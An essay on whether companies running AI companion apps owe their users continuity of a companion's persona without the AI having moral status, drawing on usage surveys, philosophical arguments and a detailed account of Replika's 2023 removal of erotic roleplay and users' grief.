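# Protecting People Who Rely on AI Companions Without Granting the AI Moral Status

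## What AI companions are and what their users rely on

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. People talk to companions by text or voice, and some give them a name, a gender and a life story. The company that runs a companion (the provider) can change its character or shut it down, usually without asking users. Some users grieve when this happens, which raises the legal and ethical question of what the provider owes them, even if the AI itself feels nothing.

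Vera (a pseudonym) is a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts whose partner, Theodore, is a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, reports that Vera started using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said. Theodore's persona now includes dark hair, a woodworking hobby and a surname. In November 2025 the two declared their love for each other.

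Her route into the relationship seems to be common. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum of more than 27,000 members and found that users tended to come to companionship through practical use, without looking for it. Reddit's interface gave them only the top-ranked posts, so the sample leans towards stories that other members liked. One member had become engaged to a chatbot called Kasper after five months, and had sent it photographs of rings to choose from.

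Because of cases like these, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion by what it does for the human, regardless of what its designer intended. California and New York have written definitions into law, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Explaining companion chatbot*. California's definition is based on capability. The system must give human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's is narrower and requires the system to retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both statutes exclude systems marketed for efficiency or technical assistance, so it is unclear whether they cover a general assistant like Vera's.

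Products built for companionship are older than the current chatbots. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic social chatbot. Replika followed in 2017 from Luka, a company whose founder had trained a model on a dead friend's messages. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users invent characters and share them.

### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A chart from that survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

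*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, counting 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". That group includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Only a fifth of the group had turned to one when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. A fifth of 27% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. A reasonable estimate is therefore that roughly one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for companionship in the ordinary sense of the word.

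*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In most of those countries, respondents most often gave the relationship a middling rating.

Dedicated companion apps probably account for the smaller part of this. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* reports that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI. Among the Elon survey's companion users, the figures are 83% and 8%, but the question covered all chatbot use, so it doesn't show which chatbot people confide in. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) suggests that companion apps are more widely used. In its survey of 1,000 US adults, 35% said they had tried one and 8% called themselves frequent users.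 These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's, though some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

The apps' own user totals are large, but they count everyone who registered, including people who opened the app only once out of curiosity. Character.AI told a bankruptcy court in October 2026 that it had about 163 million current and past users, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 puts the number still using it at about 12 million in *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026). Replika claims more than 42 million registered users, according to Ellerton's *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (2026).

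For protecting users, the number who are attached matters more than the number of accounts. The Elon survey asked its companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. It found that 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. When asked whether the AI was a friend, 31% said yes and 15% said it was more complicated.

### What makes a persona recognisable

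A companion's persona is the stable character that a user comes to know. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, distinguish personality (human-like traits such as warmth or scepticism) from personalization (adaptation to one user's history and preferences). A companion such as Theodore needs both a manner of its own and information about Vera.

No single component holds everything users rely on. The underlying language model produces the replies, and its training sets general tendencies such as how long its answers run, the kind of jokes it makes and how readily it flirts. Ordinary conversations don't change the model, so it retains nothing about the user after replying. To make up for this, the provider's software sends the model a fresh bundle of text with every message.

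The bundle begins with hidden instructions, called a system prompt, about who the model is supposed to be and how it should behave. Berrick and Gray quote Anthropic's published instructions for one 2025 version of Claude, which included a rule never to begin a reply by praising the user's question. A single line like this affects how every conversation opens. The software then adds stored memory, typically notes about the user and passages from old chats, followed by the recent conversation and the new message.

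The model writes a reply to the whole bundle. Filters may check the user's message or the reply, and may block or replace what the provider does not allow. The interface then presents the result under a name, with a face or a voice. According to court documents from a 2024 Texas case, which Rijo describes, Character.AI also used small cues at this stage: typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a message.

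Users can adjust some of these parts within limits the provider sets. In the Elon survey, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. Control is usually divided as follows, though the details differ between products.

| Part | What the user can usually change | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | At most, a choice among the versions on offer | Which model runs, when it changes and when it goes |
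| Hidden instructions | Added text about name, tone or backstory | The governing text, which users often cannot see |
| Stored memory | Individual notes, by adding or deleting them | What the system saves, and what it passes to the model |
| Filters | Sometimes a content or age setting | The rules and how strictly they apply |
| Interface | A voice, portrait or name | The available options, and access to the app |

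Control over a companion can be split further. Character.AI's users had created more than eighteen million characters by May 2026, so a user's companion may depend on a description written by a stranger. A provider that rents its underlying model from another company may be unable to keep that model running once its owner retires it. Such splits complicate any demand that the provider "keep the companion as it was".

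Suppose a woman has a companion called Ada, which asks every evening about her sister's cancer treatment and teases her drily about her cooking. If the provider installs a newer underlying model but keeps the same instructions and memory, Ada might reply with four earnest paragraphs instead of two dry sentences. If the provider instead adds an instruction to keep a professional tone, the teasing might stop. If the stored memory is lost, Ada could be as funny as before but no longer know that the woman has a sister. A stricter filter might answer each mention of cancer with a helpline number. For someone who only talks to Ada aloud, a new voice alone could make Ada seem different. In every case the app still opens, the subscription renews and Ada replies within seconds, so an engineer checking whether the service works would find no fault.

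A disruption is any change by the provider that alters, restricts or ends an existing relationship of this kind. The best-known example is Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023. Identity discontinuity is the user's feeling, after such a change, that the companion is no longer the one they knew. The term does not require the companion to have had an identity in any deeper sense. Users evidently notice these changes. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues sorted the forum posts in their study by topic, coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main groups.

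### Moral status and legal personhood

People discussing the loss of a companion easily move on to what happened to the companion itself, and they tend to confuse the two. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake and can therefore be wronged. Most people think that kicking a dog for fun wrongs the dog, whoever owns it, whereas slashing a painting may wrong its owner or the public but not the painting itself.

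Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Legislatures and courts can grant or refuse it without first settling any question about moral status. A limited company can own property, sign contracts and sue, though few people think it matters for its own sake in the way a dog does. In most legal systems, the dog is property. An AI could therefore in principle have either legal personhood or moral status without the other. A state might make an AI a legal person to make liability easier to assign, or deny personhood to an AI that could suffer.

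A duty to the user requires neither. If a storage firm burns a family's photographs, the family has a complaint against the firm. Likewise, a provider can have a duty concerning a companion but owe it only to the person who uses the companion.

Much of the existing work on AI companions already considers users without assuming that the AI has moral status. Knox and colleagues count only harms to humans and take no position on whether companions receive anything from the relationship. The forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied bans discussion of AI sentience because its moderators found that it derailed conversations about members' relationships. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, scholars propose legal categories for companions, such as consumer product, online platform, medical tool or relationship-like technology, that do not depend on the AI being a person.

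Some users care about the AI for its own sake. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who worried about what would become of the companion if the user were no longer there to talk to it. The user wanted the AI to go on, "sentient being or not". Under a duty owed only to users, that wish can count because the user holds it, but the companion itself is not owed survival.

### What a user may rely on

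Reliance means arranging one's life, feelings or spending around the expectation that something will continue. A companion user may rely on several things at once, and a disruption can remove one and leave the others intact.

One thing users rely on is a paid service. Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month, and subscribers expect the features advertised for that price. But Rijo cites research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that puts the share of companion app users who pay below 5%. Protecting only paying users would therefore leave out nearly everyone, including some of the people most attached to their companions.

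Users also rely on the record of their history with the companion, which includes conversations, pictures and the notes in its memory. For someone who talked to a companion through a divorce or an illness, this may be the fullest account of that period that exists. The record can be kept without the service, since a provider could hand over a complete archive on the day it closed, but users would no longer get replies.

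Many attached users most want the relationship itself, and for that they need continuity, the ability to go on dealing with a companion they recognise as the same one. A working app does not guarantee continuity, as Ada's case illustrates. Some change is compatible with it, since a user may accept a new voice or a better model and still recognise the companion. Because continuity is a matter of degree and the user is the judge of it, it is much harder to write into a rule than a refund or a file download. Providers nonetheless encourage people to expect it. Replika's advertising, which Ellerton quotes, promises a companion "always there to listen and to talk", and always on the user's side.

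People disagree about whether such relationships are good for their users, and the answer affects how much of this reliance deserves protection. But we must first ask whether law and ethics can protect each of the service, the record and the relationship through duties owed to the user alone.

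## Why a company might owe users continuity even if the AI has no moral status

The argument for a duty to users starts from what the provider does and leaves open what the AI is. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. The provider designs features, such as lasting memory and a warm, stable persona, that lead users to rely on a companion.
2. The provider foresees this reliance.
3. The provider profits from it.
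4. The provider alone can revise or end the relationship, and the user cannot stop it.
5. Anyone who knowingly leads other people to rely on something, and keeps control over whether it lasts, owes them reasonable protection against losing it.
6. The provider therefore owes its users protection against disruption.

Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims that are true of some products but not others. Step 4, for instance, is false of a companion that someone runs on their own computer. Step 5 is the moral claim, and most of the disagreement is about it. None of the steps is about whether the AI thinks, feels or matters. "Protection" could mean anything from a month's warning to keeping an old companion running for years. How much protection users can claim depends on why we accept step 5.

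### Munn and Weijers on digital friends

The philosophers Munn and Weijers (2021) made an early case of this kind in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, before Replika's best-known disruption. They ask readers to imagine a corporation suddenly killing their best friend. The law forbids this if the friend is human or, in many places, a pet, but they found no legislation that protected people whose friend was a chatbot.

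Munn and Weijers argued that many of Replika's users depended on it emotionally, and that anyone who read their posts would have to admit this, even a philosopher who firmly denies that people can be friends with an AI. Such users would grieve if they lost their companion, whatever the correct definition of friendship, and Munn and Weijers feared that some would become suicidal.

Munn and Weijers's main example is from late 2020, when Replika moved some features behind a paywall and many users found that their companion would no longer send hugs, which were a few words of text between asterisks. The company said the loss of hugs was an unintended side effect. Munn and Weijers want companies to voluntarily state the risks of using the service as a friend, give fair warning of major changes or closure, and tell users where to find grief support. If companies refused these responsibilities,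 the law could impose them. The authors compare this to product stewardship laws, which make manufacturers responsible for a product's environmental impact over its whole life.

Their two-page piece shows that users can suffer and that companies profit, but it doesn't explain why a companion's provider would owe its users more than other businesses owe their customers. Businesses often upset customers without owing them anything. When a café closes, some of the regulars may be heartbroken, but nobody expects the owner to direct them to a counsellor.

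### Unilateral relationship revision power

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) argues that a company might owe users continuity because it controls the relationship. Most philosophers writing about AI companions have considered two parties, the user and the AI, and asked whether the AI can be a friend. Lange adds the provider, which decides how the companion responds but takes no part in the conversation.

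Lange holds that friendships ordinarily meet three conditions. Each friend's contributions are their own and don't follow an outsider's specifications (independence). No outsider can alter at will how either friend engages with the other (non-control). And no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship formally continues (non-substitutability). Even chatting with a barista meets these conditions, because the shift manager sets the hours and the uniform but not the barista's manner. Parents can tell a nanny to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else.

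A companion fails all three conditions. The provider specifies its tone and limits, can rewrite them overnight, and can put a new underlying model behind the old name and chat history. Lange calls this unilateral relationship revision power: the provider can change how the AI interacts, and does so from outside the interaction, where the user cannot hold it to account. She can write to customer support, but she can't take the change up with the companion, because the companion didn't make it.

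Lange illustrates this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she could not hold Christian answerable for words that were not his, and Cyrano is not the man she has a relationship with. Telling her the truth would not give her anyone inside the relationship to complain to.

Lange argues that it is wrong to combine this kind of power with a design that invites users to expect, as they would in a personal relationship, that the other party is committed to them and answerable for how it treats them. The power alone is not wrong. For example, a novelist has complete power over a character, and the maker of an office suite can redesign it. Lange calls the combination a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a weighty reason against such designs, but other considerations can outweigh it.

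The argument has two parts. The first starts from the example of a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust, and the client confides her fears and family circumstances. He can't escape responsibility by saying that she chose to trust him and that he never promised anything. If he was following his firm's playbook, the firm owes her something too, because it designed the method, knew what it would do and gained from it. Step 5 rests on this reasoning.

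In the second part, Lange supposes that the firm meets all those obligations, including fair compensation and notice of changes, but continues to cultivate deep personal reliance while keeping the power to reassign the adviser whenever it likes. Lange thinks this is still objectionable, because the firm has created expectations that its structure prevents it from meeting. This claim is much more contestable, because it implies that a provider could treat every user impeccably and still do wrong by offering the product at all. The case for protecting users needs only the first part.

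Lange describes three effects on users. "Normative hollowing" means that the companion expresses care, but this commits nobody in the conversation to anything. "Displaced vulnerability" means that the user opens up to the companion, but the provider controls how it treats her, and she cannot confront the provider in the conversation. "Structural irreconcilability" means that after a bad update, nobody in the relationship can apologise or be forgiven, and even reversing the update is only another product decision by the provider.

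From these Lange derives three obligations:

- Commitment calibration: a provider should not let its companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to stand behind what the words convey.
- Separation of interests: the provider should keep its commercial interests apart from decisions to revise companions. Lange suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, compulsory notice and limits on making money from intimate disclosures.
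- Continuity assurance: a provider that cannot guarantee continuity must either stop implying it or offer substitutes, such as a portable chat history, help when the service closes, and advance notice of personality changes with a period for opting out.

Lange concedes that these measures only mitigate the problem. None of them requires the provider to keep a companion going for ever.

General-purpose assistants are a harder case, because nobody at Anthropic set out to build a partner for Vera. Lange argues that a provider that can foresee companion-like use, and permits it, has a weaker version of the same duty. It must either design the assistant to disengage from such relationships or accept the obligations that come with them. Users may not welcome this choice, because disengaging is probably cheaper for the provider and would itself be a disruption for someone like Vera.

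Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, later recast the provider as a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. The provider becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for the user, which it does through a design that expresses constancy and concern. It then owes the user loyalty, care, candour and good faith.

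To show what good faith adds, Lange imagines a provider that makes its assistant push back more often because the provider believes this is better for people. The provider expects to lose money on the change, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Users can still object that they did not sign up for the company's view of what is good for them. Changes that the law requires, or that prevent abuse or protect children, are permissible if the provider discloses them and safety is its actual reason. Companies often have mixed reasons, so Lange wants them to keep records that outsiders can review.

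### How much reliance obliges

Step 5 draws on T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which treats promising as one case of a wider duty not to mislead people about what one will do. One of its four principles, Principle M, reproduced in Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M* (2010), forbids manipulating people into doing something by leading them to expect a return one does not intend to give, when they will foreseeably suffer a significant loss. Principle D requires due care not to lead people into reasonable but false expectations that will cause them significant loss. Principle L requires anyone who has created such an expectation, deliberately or through negligence, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

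Principle F covers promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, it applies when A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, A knows that B wants to be assured of this and acts to provide that assurance, and both of them know all this about each other. A must then do it unless B releases A or has a special justification for not doing it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out that only Principle F requires A to do what A promised. The other principles let A warn B of the mistake or compensate B for the loss.

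A companion provider would violate Principle M if it sold lifetime subscriptions after deciding to close, but most providers presumably hope to stay in business. Principle F requires an open and deliberate assurance. Replika's advertising line about a companion "always there" comes close, though a court or a philosopher might consider it a slogan. A written promise to keep a particular version available until a given date would clearly fall under F. Otherwise, Principles D and L apply, and they support timely warning, practical help and perhaps compensation, but not a right to the same companion indefinitely.

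Scanlon's principles are hard to apply here because they concern what A leads B to expect of A, whereas a companion's user has expectations of the companion. The woman who talks to Ada every evening expects Ada to ask about her sister, and may never have thought about the company. But she is counting on the company to leave Ada able to ask. The company can foresee this, which is enough for the duty of care to apply.

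Joseph Raz would object to basing promises on expectations. On his view, people who promise use a power to bind themselves directly, whatever anyone expects of them. The Stanford entry credits him with asking, against theories like Scanlon's, why these expectations create obligations when so many others do not. A man who buys coffee from the same stall every morning leads the stallholder to expect him, yet he is free to switch to tea. If Raz is right, a provider that never undertook to maintain a companion has not promised to, however attached its users become. It may still have caused them a loss through carelessness. The coffee drinker didn't arrange his visits to make the stallholder depend on him, which is why steps 1 to 3 belong in the argument.

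Critics also argue that expectation theories are circular. B trusts A because A has an obligation, but A has the obligation only because B trusts A. This objection does not apply to companion users. Their expectations come from months of consistent behaviour and from the product's design, so they need not depend on a belief about what the company owes.

Robert Goodin offers a different foundation in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that we have special responsibilities to children, patients and friends because they are vulnerable to our choices, and that promises are only one way of becoming vulnerable. The more one party's choices affect another's interests, the greater the responsibility. This supports step 4, since only the provider can prevent a disruption. Lange adds that a doctor meets patients who are already ill, whereas a companion's provider helps create the vulnerability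 it then controls. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) likewise recommends that developers acknowledge a duty of care to users who may invest emotionally or financially in companions.

However, vulnerability alone is not enough to establish a duty. A singer's retirement can devastate a fan, but the singer is still free to retire. The provider differs because it deliberately built a one-to-one relationship with each user and kept sole control of it. I would therefore base step 5 on both Scanlon and Goodin. The company's design and foresight explain why it owes this user something, and its control explains why the duty is serious. This moral duty does not guarantee a legal claim, because courts apply narrower doctrines of reliance.

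### Two other routes

Immanuel Kant thought that people owe their duties concerning animals to human beings, not to the animals themselves. In his view, a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but he damages his own humanity and may become harder towards people. Some writers now make a similar argument about machines. The Prindle Post's *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?* mentions an earlier article on the site, which argued that cruelty to chatbots could become a habit.

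Like the reliance argument, this one doesn't require the AI to have moral status. But it mostly concerns how users treat their companions, and it implies little about what a provider owes them when it closes one down. One could extend it by arguing that when a company replaces companions casually, it teaches people to think of partners as replaceable. That claim about people's characters would need to be tested. Even if it were true, the duty would concern everyone's moral habits, so the woman who lost Ada would have no special complaint.

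Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel make an argument that does bear on the machine's own moral standing. Philosophers usually ask what properties a thing has, such as consciousness or a capacity to suffer, and then decide how people should treat it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel start with how people relate to the thing and argue that its moral standing grows out of that relation. People already greet their neighbours, for example, without first verifying that they are conscious. The Prindle Post quotes Coeckelbergh on an elderly person who regards Paro, a robot seal, as a pet or baby. He holds that "what needs to be discussed is that relation", not the robot's standing apart from it.

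The relational view takes users' experience seriously, but it makes an AI's moral standing depend, oddly, on who happens to be attached to it. As The Prindle Post points out, one person's bond with a chatbot does not make everyone's dealings with chatbots morally significant, and many people mainly find AI irritating. On this view, a company could give its product moral standing by making it more lovable. Lange also argues that anyone who thinks relationships confer moral status must examine the whole relationship, including the provider's power to rewrite the AI. The relational view assumes more than is needed to protect users, because their attachment already gives the provider a reason to take care, even if the companion has no moral standing.

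### Is the reliance based on an illusion?

A sceptic might say that users are relying on care the companion never had for them. On this view, when it stops acting as if it cared, they lose only a mistaken belief, and a company would not help them by preserving that belief.

Many users, though, understand what their companion is. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares talking to a chatbot with reading a novel, in which people feel real emotions about characters they know to be invented. It cites a woman who customised ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She did not believe that he was real, but said that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Someone who knows what a companion is can still sleep better after talking to it, and they lose that conversation when the service is disrupted.

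The comparison with fiction also partly supports the sceptic, because viewers mourn when a television series kills off a character, yet hardly anyone thinks the writers owe them compensation. But a provider can change a companion the user already has, whereas a reader who loves *The Idiot* can always go back to the same Prince Myshkin, since Dostoevsky cannot alter her copy. The user has also written much of the companion's story, often drawing on her own life.

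Some users come to believe that their companion loves them, and Voinea and colleagues think companies design chatbots in ways that blur the line between fiction and reality. The provider's duty to these users includes no longer encouraging the belief. A provider that designed the illusion can hardly use it as a reason for owing them nothing.

### Adults knew that the product could change

Lange argues that users' expectations of continuity come from the designed experience, even though users accept terms of service that allow changes and most adults know that apps come and go. On this view, the terms are a vendor's disclosure to a customer. They don't cancel those expectations, just as an adviser who writes "no fiduciary relationship is intended" into a contract doesn't cancel the expectations created by months of attentive conduct. Users' knowledge that they are talking to software doesn't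 settle the matter either, because the product is designed to keep that knowledge from governing how they engage.

Scanlon's work on choice gives a better answer. *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) contrasts Scanlon's account with what he calls the Forfeiture View, on which people may have to bear a burden if and only if they actively chose it. For Scanlon, choice matters because people have reason to value the opportunity to choose, and that value can make it fair to leave them with the burdens. We therefore have to look at how good the opportunity was. In Scanlon's own *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, the idea that consent is a matter of the person's will looks most plausible for a rock climber who signs a waiver. The climber can see the cliff, but a companion's user clicks "agree" when she has nothing to lose, and by the time the persona changes, leaving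 would mean losing the relationship she wanted to keep.

Still, the objection is partly right. Under Scanlon's principles, a real warning is one way to meet the duty, so Lange goes too far if the claim is that disclosure can never reduce what a provider owes. A clause that nobody reads reduces it very little, but users would have a weaker complaint if the companion had told them plainly, and more than once, that it might change or end. Repetition matters because, as Lange observes of warnings about flattery, people forget what they read at sign-up or assume it doesn't apply to the present conversation.

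### Does treating a chatbot as an equal demean the user?

In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that people who treat chatbots as moral agents fail to respect themselves. On their account, dignity is the standing of equals who can make claims on one another and recognise each other's authority to do so. A chatbot cannot return that recognition, so a user who grants it such authority is submitting to it. They compare this with the legend that Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's opinions would have been humiliated.

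They regard companions as the most extreme case, because the whole point of a companion is to treat it as a member of the moral community. In their view, relieving loneliness does not justify this, because trading one's dignity for an advantage is a standard example of failing in self-respect. They accept that many users are probably playing a conscious game of make-believe, but they say that companies do not always present it as one and that even savvy users may sometimes fall for the illusion.

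Even if van der Rijt and colleagues are right about all of this, it wouldn't follow that the provider owes users less. The senators would have had a complaint against Caligula, and van der Rijt and colleagues' own conclusion that chatbots should not emulate human agents is a criticism of the companies. One of their examples is a person who sacrifices a career to satisfy a partner's exotic household demands. If the partner then left, few people would say that person's servility had cancelled any claim to fair treatment.

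The objection does affect what form protection should take. If the relationship demeans the user, a provider should help her through its ending and be slow to restore it. People who worry about unhealthy dependence reach a similar conclusion for different reasons.

### Would protecting the bond lead to rights for the AI?

Opponents of AI rights may fear, with some reason, that a law protecting companion relationships would be a first step towards protecting the companions themselves. Knox and colleagues warn that the empathy companions evoke may create pressure to grant them rights, whether or not their designers think such rights are warranted. Munn and Weijers end their article by saying that once companies have met their responsibilities to users, "we can then turn to the thorny issue" of whether ending a chatbot violates its rights.

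A company's duty to give users continuity does not logically imply a duty to the AI. The user can waive the company's duty to her, and she can delete her companion without giving anyone a reason. If the companion had claims of its own, her consent would not be enough to justify deleting it. Legislators who want to avoid moving towards AI moral status can write the rule so that only the user holds the claim and only her loss counts towards a remedy.

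Whether protecting users would lead people to grant the AI moral status is a political question, and I know of no good evidence on it. The effect could go either way. Laws written in terms of "relationships" might accustom people to thinking of the AI as a party to one. But grieving users who have no legal remedy of their own have a motive to argue that the company wronged the companion, and giving them one would remove some of that motive.

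### If the AI does have moral status

People can accept all six steps of the argument whether they are certain that no AI could matter morally or suspect that some already do. Lange claims that the provider's power is an independent wrong to the user if companions lack the relevant mental properties, and that the analysis applies "with amplified force" if they have them.

If Ada had moral status, the user would keep her claim against the provider, but Ada might have claims too, and the two could conflict. For instance, the user might want last year's Ada back when the present Ada had an interest in not being overwritten. The provider might then have to refuse a request that it ought to grant if Ada were only software. It would still owe the user an explanation and help with her loss, because its duty to her would remain even if Ada's claim outweighed it.

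## Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023

Whether a provider owes its users continuity depends partly on whether it encouraged their reliance, foresaw it, profited from it and kept control of the companion. Researchers, reporters and a regulator have documented these facts unusually fully for Replika. In February 2023 its provider, Luka, removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. Seven weeks later it restored the feature for some of them.

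### What Luka sold

Basic conversation on Replika was free. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that a subscription cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The spouse setting's description included "Exchange vows and roleplay married life". Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. The annual fee also unlocked erotic roleplay and "spicy selfies", according to Startup Daily.

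People who have worked at Luka disagree about how far it intentionally used sexual content to attract users. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, a March 2023 Reuters report by Tong, quotes Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who by then ran another chatbot company, as saying that Replika embraced sexual content once it realised this could bring in subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder and chief executive, denied luring users with promises of sex. She said Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures, but she didn't consider them sexual because the characters were not fully naked.

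"We never promised any adult content," Kuyda said, adding that users were never meant to get so involved. The second claim is hard to believe because the app sold a setting for marriage. Luka could foresee that people who had paid to exchange vows would mind being rebuffed, whether or not it had promised them sex. In late January, when some users worried that romance might be removed, Kuyda had also assured them that the coming upgrade would take nothing away, which is much closer to a promise than an advertising slogan is.

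### The Italian order

On 2 February 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, signed an urgent order against Luka, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023). The order took effect when Luka received it. De Freitas and colleagues date it to 3 February, but that was the day of the press release.

The authority acted after journalists tested the app and reported that it gave children unsuitable replies. It found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users even when they said they were under age. It also thought that an app designed to lift people's moods and calm their anxiety could increase the risks to vulnerable people. It therefore temporarily barred Luka from processing the personal data of users in Italy, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Since a chatbot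 can't answer a message without processing it, Luka blocked the app there.

The order did not require Luka to change companions outside Italy, and it is unclear whether it prompted the worldwide removal. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order. Kuyda told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with Italy or with pressure from investors, and that she had wanted to set safety standards. But Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) recounts that on 31 March Luka asked the authority to lift the order and listed new limits on sexual conversations among the measures it had taken. This doesn't prove Kuyda wrong, because companies sometimes present regulators with decisions they made for other reasons.

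On either account, Luka chose to make the change worldwide, so Lange's exception for legally required changes would not cover it. Luka also did not meet the disclosure condition.

### The removal and the users' reaction

Luka did not announce the change beforehand, so users discovered it when their companions began answering sexual suggestions with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose, and the two were "married" in the app. In early February, Lily Rose began to rebuff him. Butterworth told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self", and another user, Andrew McCarroll, said, "The person I knew is gone."

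After Replika removed erotic roleplay, some free users, who had never had access to it, also complained that their companion's personality had changed. On 12 February Kuyda confirmed that the filters were permanent. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

Butterworth found the isolation hardest, because he didn't know how to tell the people around him that he was grieving. On a forum, he met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot, and they began texting and roleplaying with each other, with her as a wolf and him as a bear.

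### The partial restoration and the fine

On 24 March Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version of their companion, including erotic roleplay. People who had joined later did not get this option. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

Users in Italy had to wait longer. On 22 June the authority suspended its order on condition that Luka introduce an age check at registration, a waiting period to stop minors from entering a new date of birth, and a clearer privacy policy. Luka had already promised that the paid version in Italy would be romantic but not sexual, so an Italian subscriber who lost a companion in February could hope to recover only part of the relationship.

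The authority decided the case on 10 April 2025 and announced a €5 million fine on 19 May. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, it found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data before 2 February 2023 and that its privacy policy was inadequate. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model.

Luka appealed, and it may be able to challenge the authority's jurisdiction. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled an order by the same authority against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged infringements, as ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under European data protection law, the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment usually takes the lead, and Luka had told the Italian authority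 that its only European establishment was in the Netherlands.

These proceedings were about data and children, and nobody in them asked what Luka owed adults who had lost a companion. Those users would have had to seek a remedy under contract or consumer law.

### How close users felt to their companions

In 2024, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues reported five main studies of the episode. An expanded version, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It covers 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants, and adds the launch of GPT-5 as a second case, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). After both changes, users' posts became more negative, and more of them described a loss or asked for the old companion back.

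The first study surveyed 101 users recruited through Reddit forums about Replika. Each participant rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a close family member, a favourite brand, an app and their Replika. They said how satisfied they were with each relationship and how much they could count on the other party when things went wrong. They also showed how close they felt by choosing one of seven pictures of two overlapping circles. Replika scored higher than everything except a close family member on all three measures.

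De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as users feeling closer to Replika than to their best human friend, but the question was about "your close friend", who may not be their best friend. These participants were also unusual. They felt about as close to human colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and 72% had monthly subscriptions. The result describes committed fans of Replika and is weak evidence about the many people who try a companion and drift away.

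The second study asked 120 users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Kuyda helped to post the survey in Replika's official communities, so this sample too probably leaned towards loyal customers. Participants rated how much they would mourn each loss and whether life would have less meaning. On a 100-point scale, anticipated mourning averaged 64 for Replika, higher than for anything else on the list except a pet, which averaged 75. The average for a brand was 47.

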